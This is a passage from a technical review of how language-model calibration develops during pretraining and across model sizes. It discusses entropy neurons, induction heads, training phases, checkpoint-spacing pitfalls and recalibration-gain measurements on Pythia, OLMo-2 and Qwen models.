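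After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest run's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal run's and 2.08 nats below the slowest run's. By the end, the runs' losses were within 0.06 nats of one another. So the matrix can be made to form earlier or later with little effect on the final loss. The evidence is thin, though, because each setting was run only once. The matrix also holds about 42% of the parameters in these small models, compared with about 10% in Pythia 1B.

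### The null space and attention sinks

The window that He and colleagues found doesn't show when the effective null space forms. Their dictionaries explain between 81% and 92% of the variation in the rows, but null-space directions contribute almost nothing to that variation, so a dictionary could leave them out and fit just as well. A simpler measure, the drift of the matrix's most influential directions, puts the largest movement slightly earlier, just before step 256 or step 512, but those directions are at the opposite end of the spectrum from the null space. The smallest singular values could fall at the same time as these changes or much later.

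The model may also use these directions for attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in a text, that receive most of an attention head's attention when the head has nothing to contribute. Stolfo and colleagues note that Cancedda (2024) linked attention sinks to the directions with the smallest singular values, which entropy neurons also write to. If attention sinks require directions that don't disturb the predictions, training might form the null space for them, and entropy neurons might use it later. The reverse order is also possible, so finding a null space at some checkpoint wouldn't show that entropy neurons had formed by then.

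Measurements of attention give only a rough idea of when sinks could appear. *S^3* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, tracked the entropy of attention in Pythia 1.4B. This entropy is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens. On ten fixed 1,024-token passages of mathematical reasoning, it fell only during about the first 2% of training, or roughly 2,900 steps. Growing sinks would lower the entropy, but so would heads that learn to attend to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. Measuring how much attention each head gives the first token would distinguish sinks from these other patterns.

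### Induction heads and copying

An entropy neuron can work without induction heads, but it needs them, or something similar, to respond to repeated text as neuron 11.2378 does in GPT-2 Small. According to He and colleagues, Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that induction heads appear abruptly in large models, about 1% to 2% of the way through training. This is close to when Pythia's unembedding matrix reorganises. A model might therefore seem to start copying at that point partly because its unembedding matrix has only just become able to turn the heads' output into predictions. A head's attention pattern doesn't pass through that matrix, so it is a safer measure of when the head forms than the model's copying is.

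A newer measurement suggests that copying can appear at least as early in models trained on far more text. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports results for OLMo-2 1B and 7B on prompts in which some labels occur twice and others once. At the earliest checkpoint tested, step 10,000, both models already preferred the repeated label. Disabling sixteen heads that detect duplicate tokens removed this preference. In the 1B model, the margin in favour of the repeated label fell from +0.11 to −1.96. The preference may have formed before step 10,000, and the usual test for induction heads doesn't select these heads.

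In the same experiment, the 1B model learned to copy repeated labels before it learned to hold back when no label was repeated. On prompts without a repeated label, it produced a label 60% to 73% of the time at the first three checkpoints, but only 3% to 17% of the time at the last three. The drop came between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens. The 7B model's figure was already 17% at 42 billion tokens, so the delay isn't the same at every size. Entropy neurons that limit confidence during copying might also develop after copying does, but this experiment didn't examine them.

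### What the order allows

The table puts these dates on two scales. Step counts in Pythia convert to tokens at about 2.1 million per step.

| Change | Model | Share of training | Text processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding matrix reorganises | Pythia 160M, 1B and 6.9B | 0.4–1.1% | 1.1–3.4 billion tokens |
| Unembedding matrix reorganises (p = 0.12) | OLMo-2 7B | 1–3% | about 38–118 billion tokens |
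| Attention becomes concentrated | Pythia 1.4B | by about 2% | by about 6 billion tokens |
| Model copies repeated labels | OLMo-2 1B | by 0.5% | by 21 billion tokens |
| Model copies repeated labels | OLMo-2 7B | by 1.1% | by 42 billion tokens |
| Wasserstein neurons become distinct | Most Pythia sizes | by about 17% | by about 50 billion tokens |

The two windows for the unembedding matrix look similar as shares of training, but the one in OLMo-2 7B comes after about 35 times as much text as the other. A figure such as "1% of the way through" from one model family may therefore not hold for another. The order of events is also uncertain, because no single run provides all the dates and several of them are only upper limits.

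A neuron can't act through a null space or respond to induction heads before these exist, but it could still change confidence in other ways, such as by altering the logits directly. These other ways matter for Pythia, where the normalisation accounts for less than half of the effect of the neurons that Stolfo and colleagues examined. So even if a complete sequence showed that the null space formed late, neurons could have controlled confidence earlier, though not through the mechanism found in GPT-2 Small.

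A confidence neuron can also be present without affecting the output, because a long vector in the null space has no effect unless a later step rescales the hidden state. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), ablating the three strongest confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium lowered output entropy by over 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In a version fine-tuned to run without LayerNorm, the same ablation changed neither. Ordinary fine-tuning only weakened the effect, so the loss of normalisation must explain most of the difference.

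A component's role can also change during training, so we can't infer what a neuron did earlier just from what it does in the finished model. In OLMo-2 7B, disabling the duplicate-token heads at an early checkpoint made the model produce more labels on prompts without repetition. Disabling them in the finished model had the opposite effect.

### Measuring the neurons at each checkpoint

Researchers could run the existing tests, with few changes, on public checkpoints. Pythia 410M is a good candidate because Stolfo and colleagues found both kinds of neuron in it. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained this model and four smaller ones nine more times each, with new random seeds, and released about 7,000 checkpoints. Comparing the ten copies of Pythia 410M would show whether the neurons form at a consistent time in training.

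The first measurement is the null-space share of a neuron's output weights, the $\rho$ defined earlier. Its value at checkpoint $t$, $\rho_t$, must be computed from that checkpoint's output weights and null space. Before computing the null space, researchers should subtract the average row of the unembedding matrix from every row. Otherwise, a direction that raises every logit equally could have a large singular value even though it has no effect on the probabilities.

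The result means little without the singular values, because every matrix has a dozen directions with the smallest singular values, even an untrained one in which those directions matter almost as much as the rest. $\rho_t$ can also rise without any change in the neuron's weights. If the neuron writes in a fixed direction and the matrix gradually comes to map that direction to almost zero, $\rho_t$ goes from near zero to near one. Recomputing $\rho_t$ with the null space of the final checkpoint would help distinguish changes in the neuron from changes in the matrix.

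Such comparisons need care because the space of hidden states can rotate during training. He et al. encountered this problem when they decoded hidden states of Pythia 1B from step 1,000 with the final unembedding matrix. Accuracy on verb agreement rose from 0.800 to 0.925, but after they rotated the final matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566.

The second measurement is the share of the neuron's effect that depends on the normalisation. It requires running each checkpoint on text and using the neuron's average activation from that same checkpoint. Early in training, the direct and total effects may both be tiny, which makes the share unreliable. If the total effect is 0.0002 nats and the direct effect is 0.0001 nats, the share is 50%, but the neuron hardly matters. The share can also be negative, since the direct effect may exceed the total. A report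 of the share should therefore include the total effect. For token frequency neurons, researchers would instead measure the share that depends on the token frequency direction.

Neither measurement can show whether the neuron improves calibration. The first uses only weights, and the second uses the size of changes in loss but not their direction. Suppose a neuron lowers the model's confidence from 0.9 to 0.8 on every prediction, entirely through the normalisation. Removing it raises the ECE from 0 to 0.1 if the model is right 80% of the time, but lowers the ECE from 0.1 to 0 if the model is right 90% of the time. The null-space share and the normalisation share could be the same in both cases.

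The third measurement closes this gap:

$$\Delta\text{ECE}_t = \text{ECE}_t(\text{neurons ablated}) - \text{ECE}_t(\text{intact})$$

A positive value means the neurons improve calibration at that checkpoint. Both terms need the same text and bins, because otherwise random variation could hide a small effect. Comparing the recalibration gain with and without the neurons would extend the test from the top token to the whole distribution. Ablating the neurons as a group is safer than ablating them one at a time, because the remaining neurons may compensate for a single missing one.

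Ablating neurons could also raise the ECE by damaging the model, whatever the neurons normally do. Kong and colleagues controlled for a similar problem by comparing their ablation with an ablation of ordinary neurons that damaged the model's predictions equally. If the confidence neurons do regulate confidence, ablating them should raise the ECE more than ablating ordinary neurons does when both ablations increase the loss by the same amount.

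The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely these tests can date a change. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a quick way to date a skill in Pythia, using binary search to find the first checkpoint that gives the correct answer. This works because a skill, once learned, stays learned. Confidence neurons might become useful, stop being useful and then become useful again, so the three measurements need every checkpoint. The gap between steps 512 and 1,000 is also wide for events this early. The Hugging Face page *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* offers a rerun with more closely spaced checkpoints, made because the original ones were too far apart to resolve another early change.

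If the ECE on ordinary text levelled off while $\Delta\text{ECE}_t$ was still no larger than for ordinary neurons, these neurons couldn't have caused the early calibration. If the two changed together, the neurons might be the cause, but ablation alone couldn't prove it. The rest of a trained network has adapted to these neurons, so removing them can harm calibration even if the network could have become calibrated without them. Testing that possibility would require training a model in which such neurons can't form, for example one without a final normalisation, and checking whether it becomes calibrated just as early.

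## Whether calibration belongs to a particular phase of training

Two hypotheses could explain how language models become calibrated. The first is that minimising the next-token loss is enough. Calibration error should then be small whenever no easy correction to the model's probabilities would lower the loss further, whatever the model has learned so far. Nakkiran and colleagues hold a version of this view. They expect models trained with the cross-entropy loss to be calibrated, and warn that training with other objectives, such as reinforcement learning, can break calibration.

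The second hypothesis is that calibration depends on a phase of training in which the model acquires a particular capability or component, such as induction heads. If so, calibration error should stay large until that phase and fall sharply during it. A model that never goes through the phase should stay miscalibrated.

Under both hypotheses, a model can be poorly calibrated at the very start of training, because even easy corrections take some time to learn. Under the first hypothesis but not the second, the model would still become calibrated if researchers blocked the component and kept minimising the loss, though it might be less accurate.

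The second hypothesis can't be true of calibration in general, because the earlier frequency-only model is fully calibrated without using any context. At most, a model could need a particular phase of training to stay calibrated as its predictions become more informative.

### From word frequencies to longer patterns

Language models learn overall word frequencies first. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unigram distribution and the predictions of four models throughout training. All four approached the unigram distribution early and then moved away from it. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, found the same early stage in machine translation models. These models took hundreds or even thousands of updates to reach it.

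*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracked next-word predictions across over 1,400 checkpoints. These included checkpoints of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, several copies of GPT-2, and small models trained for the study. Some of the small models were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, which process text through a running memory instead of attention heads.

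At each checkpoint, they recorded the log-probability of about 78,000 words in natural sentences that weren't in the training data, and they checked their results on another 39,000. They then fitted a linear regression that predicted these log-probabilities from three properties of each word:

- its log frequency in the training text (unigram);
- its log 5-gram probability, which is based on how often it follows the four words before it;
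- its semantic similarity to the context, computed from word vectors made by a separate program.

At first, the coefficient of frequency rose sharply from about zero and the coefficient of semantic similarity rose with it, while 5-gram probability had no positive effect. Then the frequency coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. Finally, all three began to level off. In simple correlations, the predictions matched unigram probabilities best at first, then probabilities based on one previous word, and so on up to four. The influence of frequency fell further in larger models.

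The three properties explained the most variance, between 86% and 98% depending on the model, when the effect of frequency peaked. The share then fell, but never below 50%. The 98% figure therefore applies to models that have learned little beyond word frequencies, and the three properties explain the largest models at the end of training least well.

A model can be calibrated at every stage of this sequence. Suppose "York" makes up one word in 5,000 of a text but 30% of the words that follow "New". A model that uses only word frequencies gives "York" a probability of 0.0002 everywhere, and a model that also uses the previous word gives it 0.3 after "New". Both probabilities match how often "York" occurs where the models assign them. In general, a model is fully calibrated if it outputs the true frequencies given some summary of the context, however crude. A better summary lowers the loss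 by reducing the missed information.

Michaelov and colleagues' regressions can't show whether real models stay calibrated during training, because the share of variance explained doesn't depend on the scale of the log-probabilities. Suppose three words have frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A model that squares these and rescales them to sum to one outputs 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Its log-probabilities are a perfect linear function of log frequency, so frequency explains 100% of their variance, but the model is overconfident, and its average loss is 0.062 nats per word higher than if it had output the true frequencies. The divergence that Chang and Bergen measured would detect this error, because it is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

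Michaelov and colleagues also describe the models as overfitting to these word statistics, and conclude that the models overpredict common words relative to 5-gram probability. This need not be miscalibration, because a perfectly calibrated model could also have a positive frequency coefficient. Most sequences of four words are rare, so estimates of what follows them are unreliable, and a good predictor should also give some weight to overall word frequency.

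### Expansion and compression of hidden states

Other researchers have looked for phases inside the network. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, ran checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia on 15,000 passages of web text and collected the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each passage. They then measured how many directions these hidden states spread across, using

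$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction. If the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, RankMe is 100. If one direction has 90% of it and another has 10%, RankMe is about 1.4. A second measure, αReQ, is how quickly the variance shrinks from the largest direction to the smallest. It usually falls when RankMe rises, and vice versa.

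Li and colleagues found that the hidden states went through three phases in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in the OLMo-2 models. The hidden states first collapsed onto a few directions while the learning rate was still rising. RankMe then grew two- to threefold. After that, the variance became concentrated in the main directions again. OLMo-2 7B repeated the expansion and compression later in training.

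During the expansion, the probabilities that Pythia models gave to answers increasingly followed short word sequences in the training text, and this match peaked near the end of the phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose mostly during the compression that followed. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, rose in both phases.

Li and colleagues call the expansion "entropy-seeking", but they mean the entropy of the variance shares $p_i$, not of the next-token probabilities. Doubling every weight in the unembedding matrix would make the model much more confident without changing RankMe, because the hidden states would stay the same. The two entropies can also move in opposite directions. In a small artificial model that Li and colleagues analysed, predictions for common classes became more confident during the expansion.

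That artificial model may also explain why the phases occur. It is a linear network trained with cross-entropy loss, and it went through all three phases only if some classes were more common than others and the hidden state had fewer dimensions than there were classes. When either condition was missing, the hidden states expanded and then levelled off. Both conditions hold for language models, so the phases may result from minimising the next-token loss. However, the model is far simpler than a transformer, and Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational.

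### Comparing the phases with calibration

On ordinary text, the ECE that Zhu and colleagues measured fell very early, at roughly the same time as the hidden states collapsed and the models learned word frequencies. It then stayed low and hardly changed during the expansion and compression phases, which take up the rest of training. This is strong evidence that next-token confidence calibration doesn't depend on either later phase. It also doesn't seem to depend on the ability to answer factual questions, which mostly came later.

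If calibration depends on a phase, that phase must therefore come very early. Learning word frequencies is one candidate, but it doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses, because shifting each token's logit to match its frequency is an easy correction that should also come first if only the loss matters. Reorganisation of the unembedding matrix and the formation of induction heads are better candidates, because both happen in roughly the first 2% of training.

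A third candidate comes from Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. They used 96 long documents to study Pythia 1.4B, the model whose ECE Zhu and colleagues followed. For each document and layer, they measured how easily the document's hidden states can be told apart from those of other documents, and how many directions they vary in. In fully trained models, these two measurements settle in a small region as the text passes through the layers. In Pythia 1.4B, the share of deep-layer measurements inside that region jumped from almost zero to the vast majority between steps 256 and 512. This jump may be related to the early fall in ECE, but both were measured at checkpoints too far apart to show which came first.

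Calibration on facts and exam questions changed more slowly. As discussed earlier, the falls in ECE could simply reflect better prediction of names on T-REx and lower overall confidence on MMLU. They therefore don't show that calibration depends on a later phase, although the improvement on T-REx could match the compression phase.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

The spacing of checkpoints affects how sudden a change appears. Suppose calibration error falls at a constant rate over the first 8,000 steps, and researchers measure it at steps 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. Half of the fall happens between the last two measurements. If the graph gives equal width to each doubling of the step, as is common, the error seems to drop abruptly near the end. Evenly spaced checkpoints can also make early changes look sudden. If the first two are at steps 0 and 1,000, a smooth fall over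 the first 900 steps looks immediate.

This problem affects Song and colleagues' jump. Pythia has no public checkpoints between steps 256 and 512, and the model processes about half a billion tokens in that interval. Their measure also counts how many states have crossed a boundary, so if all the documents drift towards the boundary together, the count can jump even though each document moves smoothly. A related measure, of how strongly nearby paths through the layers converge, changed without a jump. But Song and colleagues estimated it from groups of neighbouring checkpoints, which would have blurred any jump.

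ECE can also jump when a model changes smoothly. In the earlier two-context example, token "a" comes next 80% of the time in one context and 20% in the other. Suppose a model starts by giving "a" a probability of 0.5 in both contexts and gradually learns to distinguish them.

| Probability of "a" in the two contexts | Accuracy | ECE | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.693 |
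| 0.51 and 0.49 | 80% | 0.29 | 0.681 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.555 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 80% | 0 | 0.500 |

A change of only 0.01 in the probabilities raises the accuracy from 50% to 80% and the ECE from 0 to 0.29, because the top token is now usually right but the confidence is still barely above one half. The loss changes by only 0.012 nats. The ECE then falls steadily as the probabilities approach 0.8 and 0.2. Someone who saw only the ECE might conclude that something damaged calibration and a later component repaired it, even though the model improved smoothly throughout.

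The example also suggests that models should be briefly underconfident whenever they learn a new distinction. A real model learns many thousands of distinctions at different times, so these errors would mostly disappear in an average over ordinary text. If it learned many of them at once, the average ECE could rise for a while. This rise would be consistent with the loss hypothesis if further training then removed the error.

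Even with the same checkpoints, a change can look sudden or gradual depending on which tokens researchers include. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia recipe and measured how much it benefited from extra context by comparing its loss at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. Over all text, this benefit increased suddenly when the model learned to copy repeated sequences. The sudden increase disappeared when the analysis included only texts in which copying couldn't predict either token.

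### Why shared timing isn't enough

An early fall in ECE could coincide with the formation of induction heads even if neither affects the other. Many things change quickly in the first 1% or 2% of training, so any two of them are likely to coincide. They may also share a cause, since the loss is falling fastest and the learning rate is rising to its maximum during this period.

A study of a different property shows how a close match in timing can fail to identify a cause. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) examines how well a model's predictions explain the time people take to read each word. This fit improves early in pretraining and then gets worse in many models. On three of the four sets of reading data, the peak closely coincided with the formation of specialised attention heads. This was true even though the peak came after very different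 amounts of training in different models, including several versions of Pythia and small GPT-2 models.

They then tested whether the specialised heads caused the decline by disabling them in trained models, which should have improved the fit if the heads were responsible. More than half of the checkpoints showed no significant relationship between how specialised a head was and the effect of disabling it, and none of the relationships remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The direction of the relationship also tended to differ between GPT-2 and Pythia.

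In a final experiment, they trained two-layer GPT-2 models while penalising the attention patterns of specialised heads. Penalising heads that follow grammatical relations usually improved the final fit, while penalising copying had mixed effects. In many cases, neither penalty stopped the decline completely. The heads, or something that forms with them, may still contribute to the decline, but the match in timing made their role look much stronger than the interventions did. Calibration research has so far produced mostly evidence from timing.

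### Removing a phase

No published experiment seems to have measured calibration after removing an early phase of pretraining. A few experiments have removed or weakened an early phase but measured something else.

Meister and colleagues found a way to skip the stage in which a model learns word frequencies. In their translation models, the logits are the sum of a part that depends on the context and a fixed bias $b_i$ for each token. They set each bias to the logarithm of the token's frequency before training, so that

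$$p_i \propto f_i \, e^{w_i \cdot h}$$

Here $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$, $w_i$ is its row in the final weight matrix and $h$ is the hidden state. If all the products $w_i \cdot h$ were zero, the model would output the unigram distribution and be fully calibrated before its first training step. Models with the unigram starting bias translated as well as or better than models with a standard one on five of six datasets.

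This result suggests that models don't need to learn word frequencies gradually to learn other things. It doesn't show how well calibrated the models were, and they would be poor subjects for testing that because Meister and colleagues trained them with label smoothing. This method replaces 10% of each training target with an even spread over all tokens, so the loss is lowest when the model is underconfident. For example, the best confidence for a token that is certain to come next is about 0.9. A better test would be to make the same change to the starting bias of a model trained without label smoothing.

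Şahin and colleagues removed the sudden onset of copying. They trained a second model, HAPAX, ignoring the loss on every token that completed a pair of neighbouring tokens already seen in the same context. This excluded 31.7% of the training tokens. By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for HAPAX. A control model trained with the same number of tokens ignored at random reached 93.5%, so the drop came from which tokens were ignored.

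HAPAX still learned tasks whose answers can't be copied, such as naming a country's capital after five examples, and it learned them at about the same time as the ordinary model. When the answer didn't appear in any of the examples, its average accuracy over 34 such tasks was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Researchers had suspected that the onset of copying made many such abilities possible, and this experiment weakens that idea considerably. Calibration might not depend on copying either, but Şahin and colleagues compared the models' accuracy and loss, not their calibration.

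Measuring the ECE of HAPAX on ordinary text wouldn't settle whether calibration requires strong copying. Its training loss excludes the cases where copying a repeated pair is right but includes cases where copying is wrong, so the model learns to give repeated continuations too little probability. Its validation loss at step 5,000 was 3.76 nats, compared with 2.67 for the ordinary model, and some of this difference is probably calibration error. Both hypotheses predict poor calibration on ordinary text, one because the model lacks induction heads and the other because its training loss left out the relevant tokens. A fair test would use held-out text with the same tokens excluded. If HAPAX became calibrated on that text as early as the ordinary model did, strong copying couldn't be necessary.

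Aoyama and Wilcox's penalty would give a cleaner test because it keeps every token in the loss. The penalty applies only to attention weights, so a model can change the temperature or the logit of a common token without increasing it. If the loss hypothesis is right, the penalised models should become calibrated on ordinary text even though they copy less.

Researchers could also study this without training new models. Michaelov and colleagues released 73 checkpoints from the first 4,000 steps of each of their small models, with six random seeds for each of the three designs. Measuring the recalibration gain at these checkpoints would date the early improvement much more precisely than the Pythia checkpoints can. If the improvement came equally early in Mamba and RWKV, calibration couldn't depend on attention heads, although these models may develop other ways to copy.

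## How calibration changes with model size

Researchers often report that larger language models are better calibrated, but most of these reports rely on multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, small and large models differ far less in calibration. Better calibration in larger models is a little surprising if calibration follows from minimising the next-token loss, because a small model should then be calibrated too, as long as it can represent the necessary corrections.

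### Where the claim comes from

Early studies of older kinds of neural network suggested that larger ones were more overconfident, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025). *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that Google's T5 and similar language models gave poorly calibrated probabilities to candidate answers to questions. Their calibration improved when the researchers worded each answer in several ways and supplied relevant evidence, so part of the problem was sensitivity to wording.

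The claim that calibration improves with model size became prominent in 2022. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, credit Srivastava and colleagues (2022) with showing this on BIG-bench, a large and varied collection of tasks. Kadavath and colleagues then studied it in more detail using four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They tested the models on all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, as well as MMLU, the logic test LogiQA, the reading test QuALITY, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are meant to be tempting.

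Each prompt contained a question, a list of lettered options and the word "Answer:". The researchers measured the probability of each letter. Because every option is represented by a single token, the wording of the answer doesn't affect its probability.

In almost all cases, the larger models had a lower ECE. Five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. The largest models could be well calibrated even on LogiQA, which was difficult for them, and on TruthfulQA.

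These ECE values aren't directly comparable with those from the Pythia study by Zhu and colleagues, because Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of their ten bins, whereas Zhu and colleagues used bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues' calibration curves include the probabilities of all the options, but their ECE uses only the highest. They note that including every option would lower the ECE, so the curves may make the models look better calibrated than the ECE does.

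### The effect of the answer format

Small changes to the format could undo much of this good calibration. In BIG-bench's default format, the options have no letters and the model has to write out its answer in full. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration was worse in this format than with lettered options.

Replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and giving it 20 examples didn't solve the problem. A large model can therefore be well calibrated on one version of a test and poorly calibrated on another with nearly the same questions.

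Another test turned each BIG-bench question into two true-or-false questions, one proposing the correct answer and the other a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated here too, but overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Calibration again improved with size. The model had more difficulty judging answers it had written itself. Without examples in the prompt, the probability it gave that such an answer was true usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated.

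### GPT-4 and other comparisons between models

GPT-4 is weak evidence that calibration improves with model size, although it is often cited as support. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) among the studies that found good calibration in pretrained models, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and training compute, so nobody outside the company can use it to plot calibration against size.

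*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 was right 93% of the time where its average confidence was 0.96, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar confidence. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the models could also differ in training data and post-training.

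Post-training alone can greatly change a model's calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three tests. Such a change may not show up in accuracy, since OpenAI found that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions on average.

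In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations under the same conditions and found that the relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the task and on how they prompted the models. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions.

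The HellaSwag result contradicts the idea that calibration always improves as models become more capable. It doesn't show that larger models are worse calibrated, because it relates calibration to accuracy, not size. One of the three most accurate models had 52 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as another model with 530 billion.

Newer studies mostly find that calibration improves with model size, though unevenly. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* tested the Qwen3 family, including its base models, with three ways of estimating confidence. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters consistently had a lower ECE than smaller ones, but the improvement levelled off, and the 8-billion-parameter model was competitive.

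*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that earlier research repeatedly found better calibration in larger models. Its own measures, which test how well confidence estimates hold up under variations in language, improved only mildly with size, and often inconsistently across models and methods. The trend also depends on what researchers measure. Nakkiran and colleagues found that size had no significant effect on the semantic calibration of base models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, the effect of size on calibration in long generated texts varied with the kind of text.

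### Testing the whole next-token distribution

Multiple-choice tests check a few probabilities in an artificial format. To test the whole distribution on ordinary text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the recalibration gain of 45 public models. These included 10 Pythia models, 13 Qwen models, and 22 from DataDecide and Delphi, two open families that cover a range of sizes. They used passages from 96 web documents collected in August 2026, which gave 92,160 predictions for each Pythia model.

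Their simplest map changes only the probability of the top token. If this probability is $p$, the map replaces it with

$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

and rescales the other tokens so that all probabilities still sum to one. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, nothing changes. An $a$ below 1 moves confidences towards one half, and $b$ raises or lowers them all. For example, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0$ would lower a confidence of 0.9 to 0.853, and a second token with a probability of 0.06 would rise to 0.088. The order of the remaining tokens and the ratios between them stay the same.

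Three other maps can change the whole distribution. The first is a single temperature. The second, the vector map, gives each vocabulary token its own scale and offset, or about 100,000 adjustable numbers for Pythia. The third is a small neural network that takes all the log-probabilities as input, so it can adjust one token's probability based on those of others.

The table gives the gains for Pythia in thousandths of a bit per byte of text. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes it easier to compare models that use different tokenizers. A negative value means the map slightly raised the loss on new text.

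| Parameters | Top-token map | Temperature | Vector map | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 0.226 | −0.001 | 2.192 | 1.975 |
| 31 million | 0.014 | 0.110 | 2.144 | 1.564 |
| 70 million | 0.107 | −0.014 | 3.614 | 1.828 |
| 160 million | 0.004 | 0.407 | 2.753 | 1.689 |
| 410 million | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.948 | 0.647 |
| 1 billion | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.643 | 0.497 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.129 | 0.100 | 0.574 | 0.441 |
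| 2.8 billion | 0.131 | 0.082 | 0.699 | 0.354 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.718 | 0.476 |
| 12 billion | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.784 | 0.570 |

These gains are all small. The largest, from the vector map on the 70-million-parameter model, is about 0.33% of that model's loss, just under the 0.34% upper limit given earlier for all 45 models.

The top-token map shows no steady improvement with size in Pythia. Its gain is 0.0004% of the loss at 160 million parameters and 0.044% at 12 billion, the highest percentage for this map among all 45 models. Even the higher figure is only about 0.001 nats per prediction, roughly the extra loss from confidence that is near one half and off by two percentage points.

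The almost perfect result at 160 million parameters is also misleading. Applying a single temperature improved that model's predictions about 100 times as much as the top-token map did. This suggests that the model's confidence in its top token was about right, but that it divided the remaining probability poorly among the other tokens.

By contrast, the gains from the vector map and the neural network fall sharply between 160 million and 1 billion parameters, then change little. For the vector map, the 95% interval is 2.14 to 3.36 at 160 million parameters and 0.57 to 1.01 at 12 billion, so the difference is unlikely to come from the choice of documents. These intervals come from resampling the documents while keeping the fitted maps fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty from fitting the maps.

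The other families don't follow a single pattern either. In Qwen2.5, the top-token gain fell almost steadily from 0.174 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.007 at 72 billion. In Delphi, it fell unevenly from 0.133 at 447 million parameters to −0.019 at 9.7 billion, and the vector map's gain fell from 2.97 to 0.86. In the DataDecide models trained on C4, the top-token gain showed no clear trend. In Qwen3, the vector map's gain was about the same at 0.6 billion parameters as at 14 billion.

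Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the ECE with 15 equal-width bins. It ranged from 0.44 to 1.64 percentage points across the Pythia models and from 0.57 to 1.33 across Qwen2.5. Between the 0.5-billion and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, the ECE fell by 0.69 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.91. Between 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, it fell by a further 0.07 points, which could be due to chance.

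An ECE this low can't fall much further. With 92,160 predictions spread evenly over 15 bins, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.4 percentage points by chance. These results fit Zhu and colleagues' finding that Pythia models of all sizes have a similar ECE on the Pile.

### Why a small gain proves little by itself

As noted earlier, a map outside the chosen family might still help when the measured gain is small. If $C$ is the calibration error, $c(q)$ the actual token frequencies when the model outputs $q$, and $g$ the fitted map, then

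$$L(q) - L(g \circ q) = C - \mathbb{E}\,\text{KL}\bigl(c(q)\,\|\,g(q)\bigr) \le C$$

The left side is the gain. The subtracted term is the calibration error that remains after the correction, and it can't be negative. The gain is therefore a lower bound on the original calibration error, and equals it only if the map corrects every output perfectly.

A simple map can miss much of the calibration error, as in the earlier example with three tokens. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, but they come next 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, so the calibration error is $0.2 \ln 3$, or about 0.22 nats. The top-token map doesn't reduce this error, because the top probability is already correct. The vector map could correct it by raising the third token's probability and lowering the second's. But if the model made the same mistake with different tokens in different contexts, these adjustments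 could cancel out, and the vector map might barely reduce the error either.

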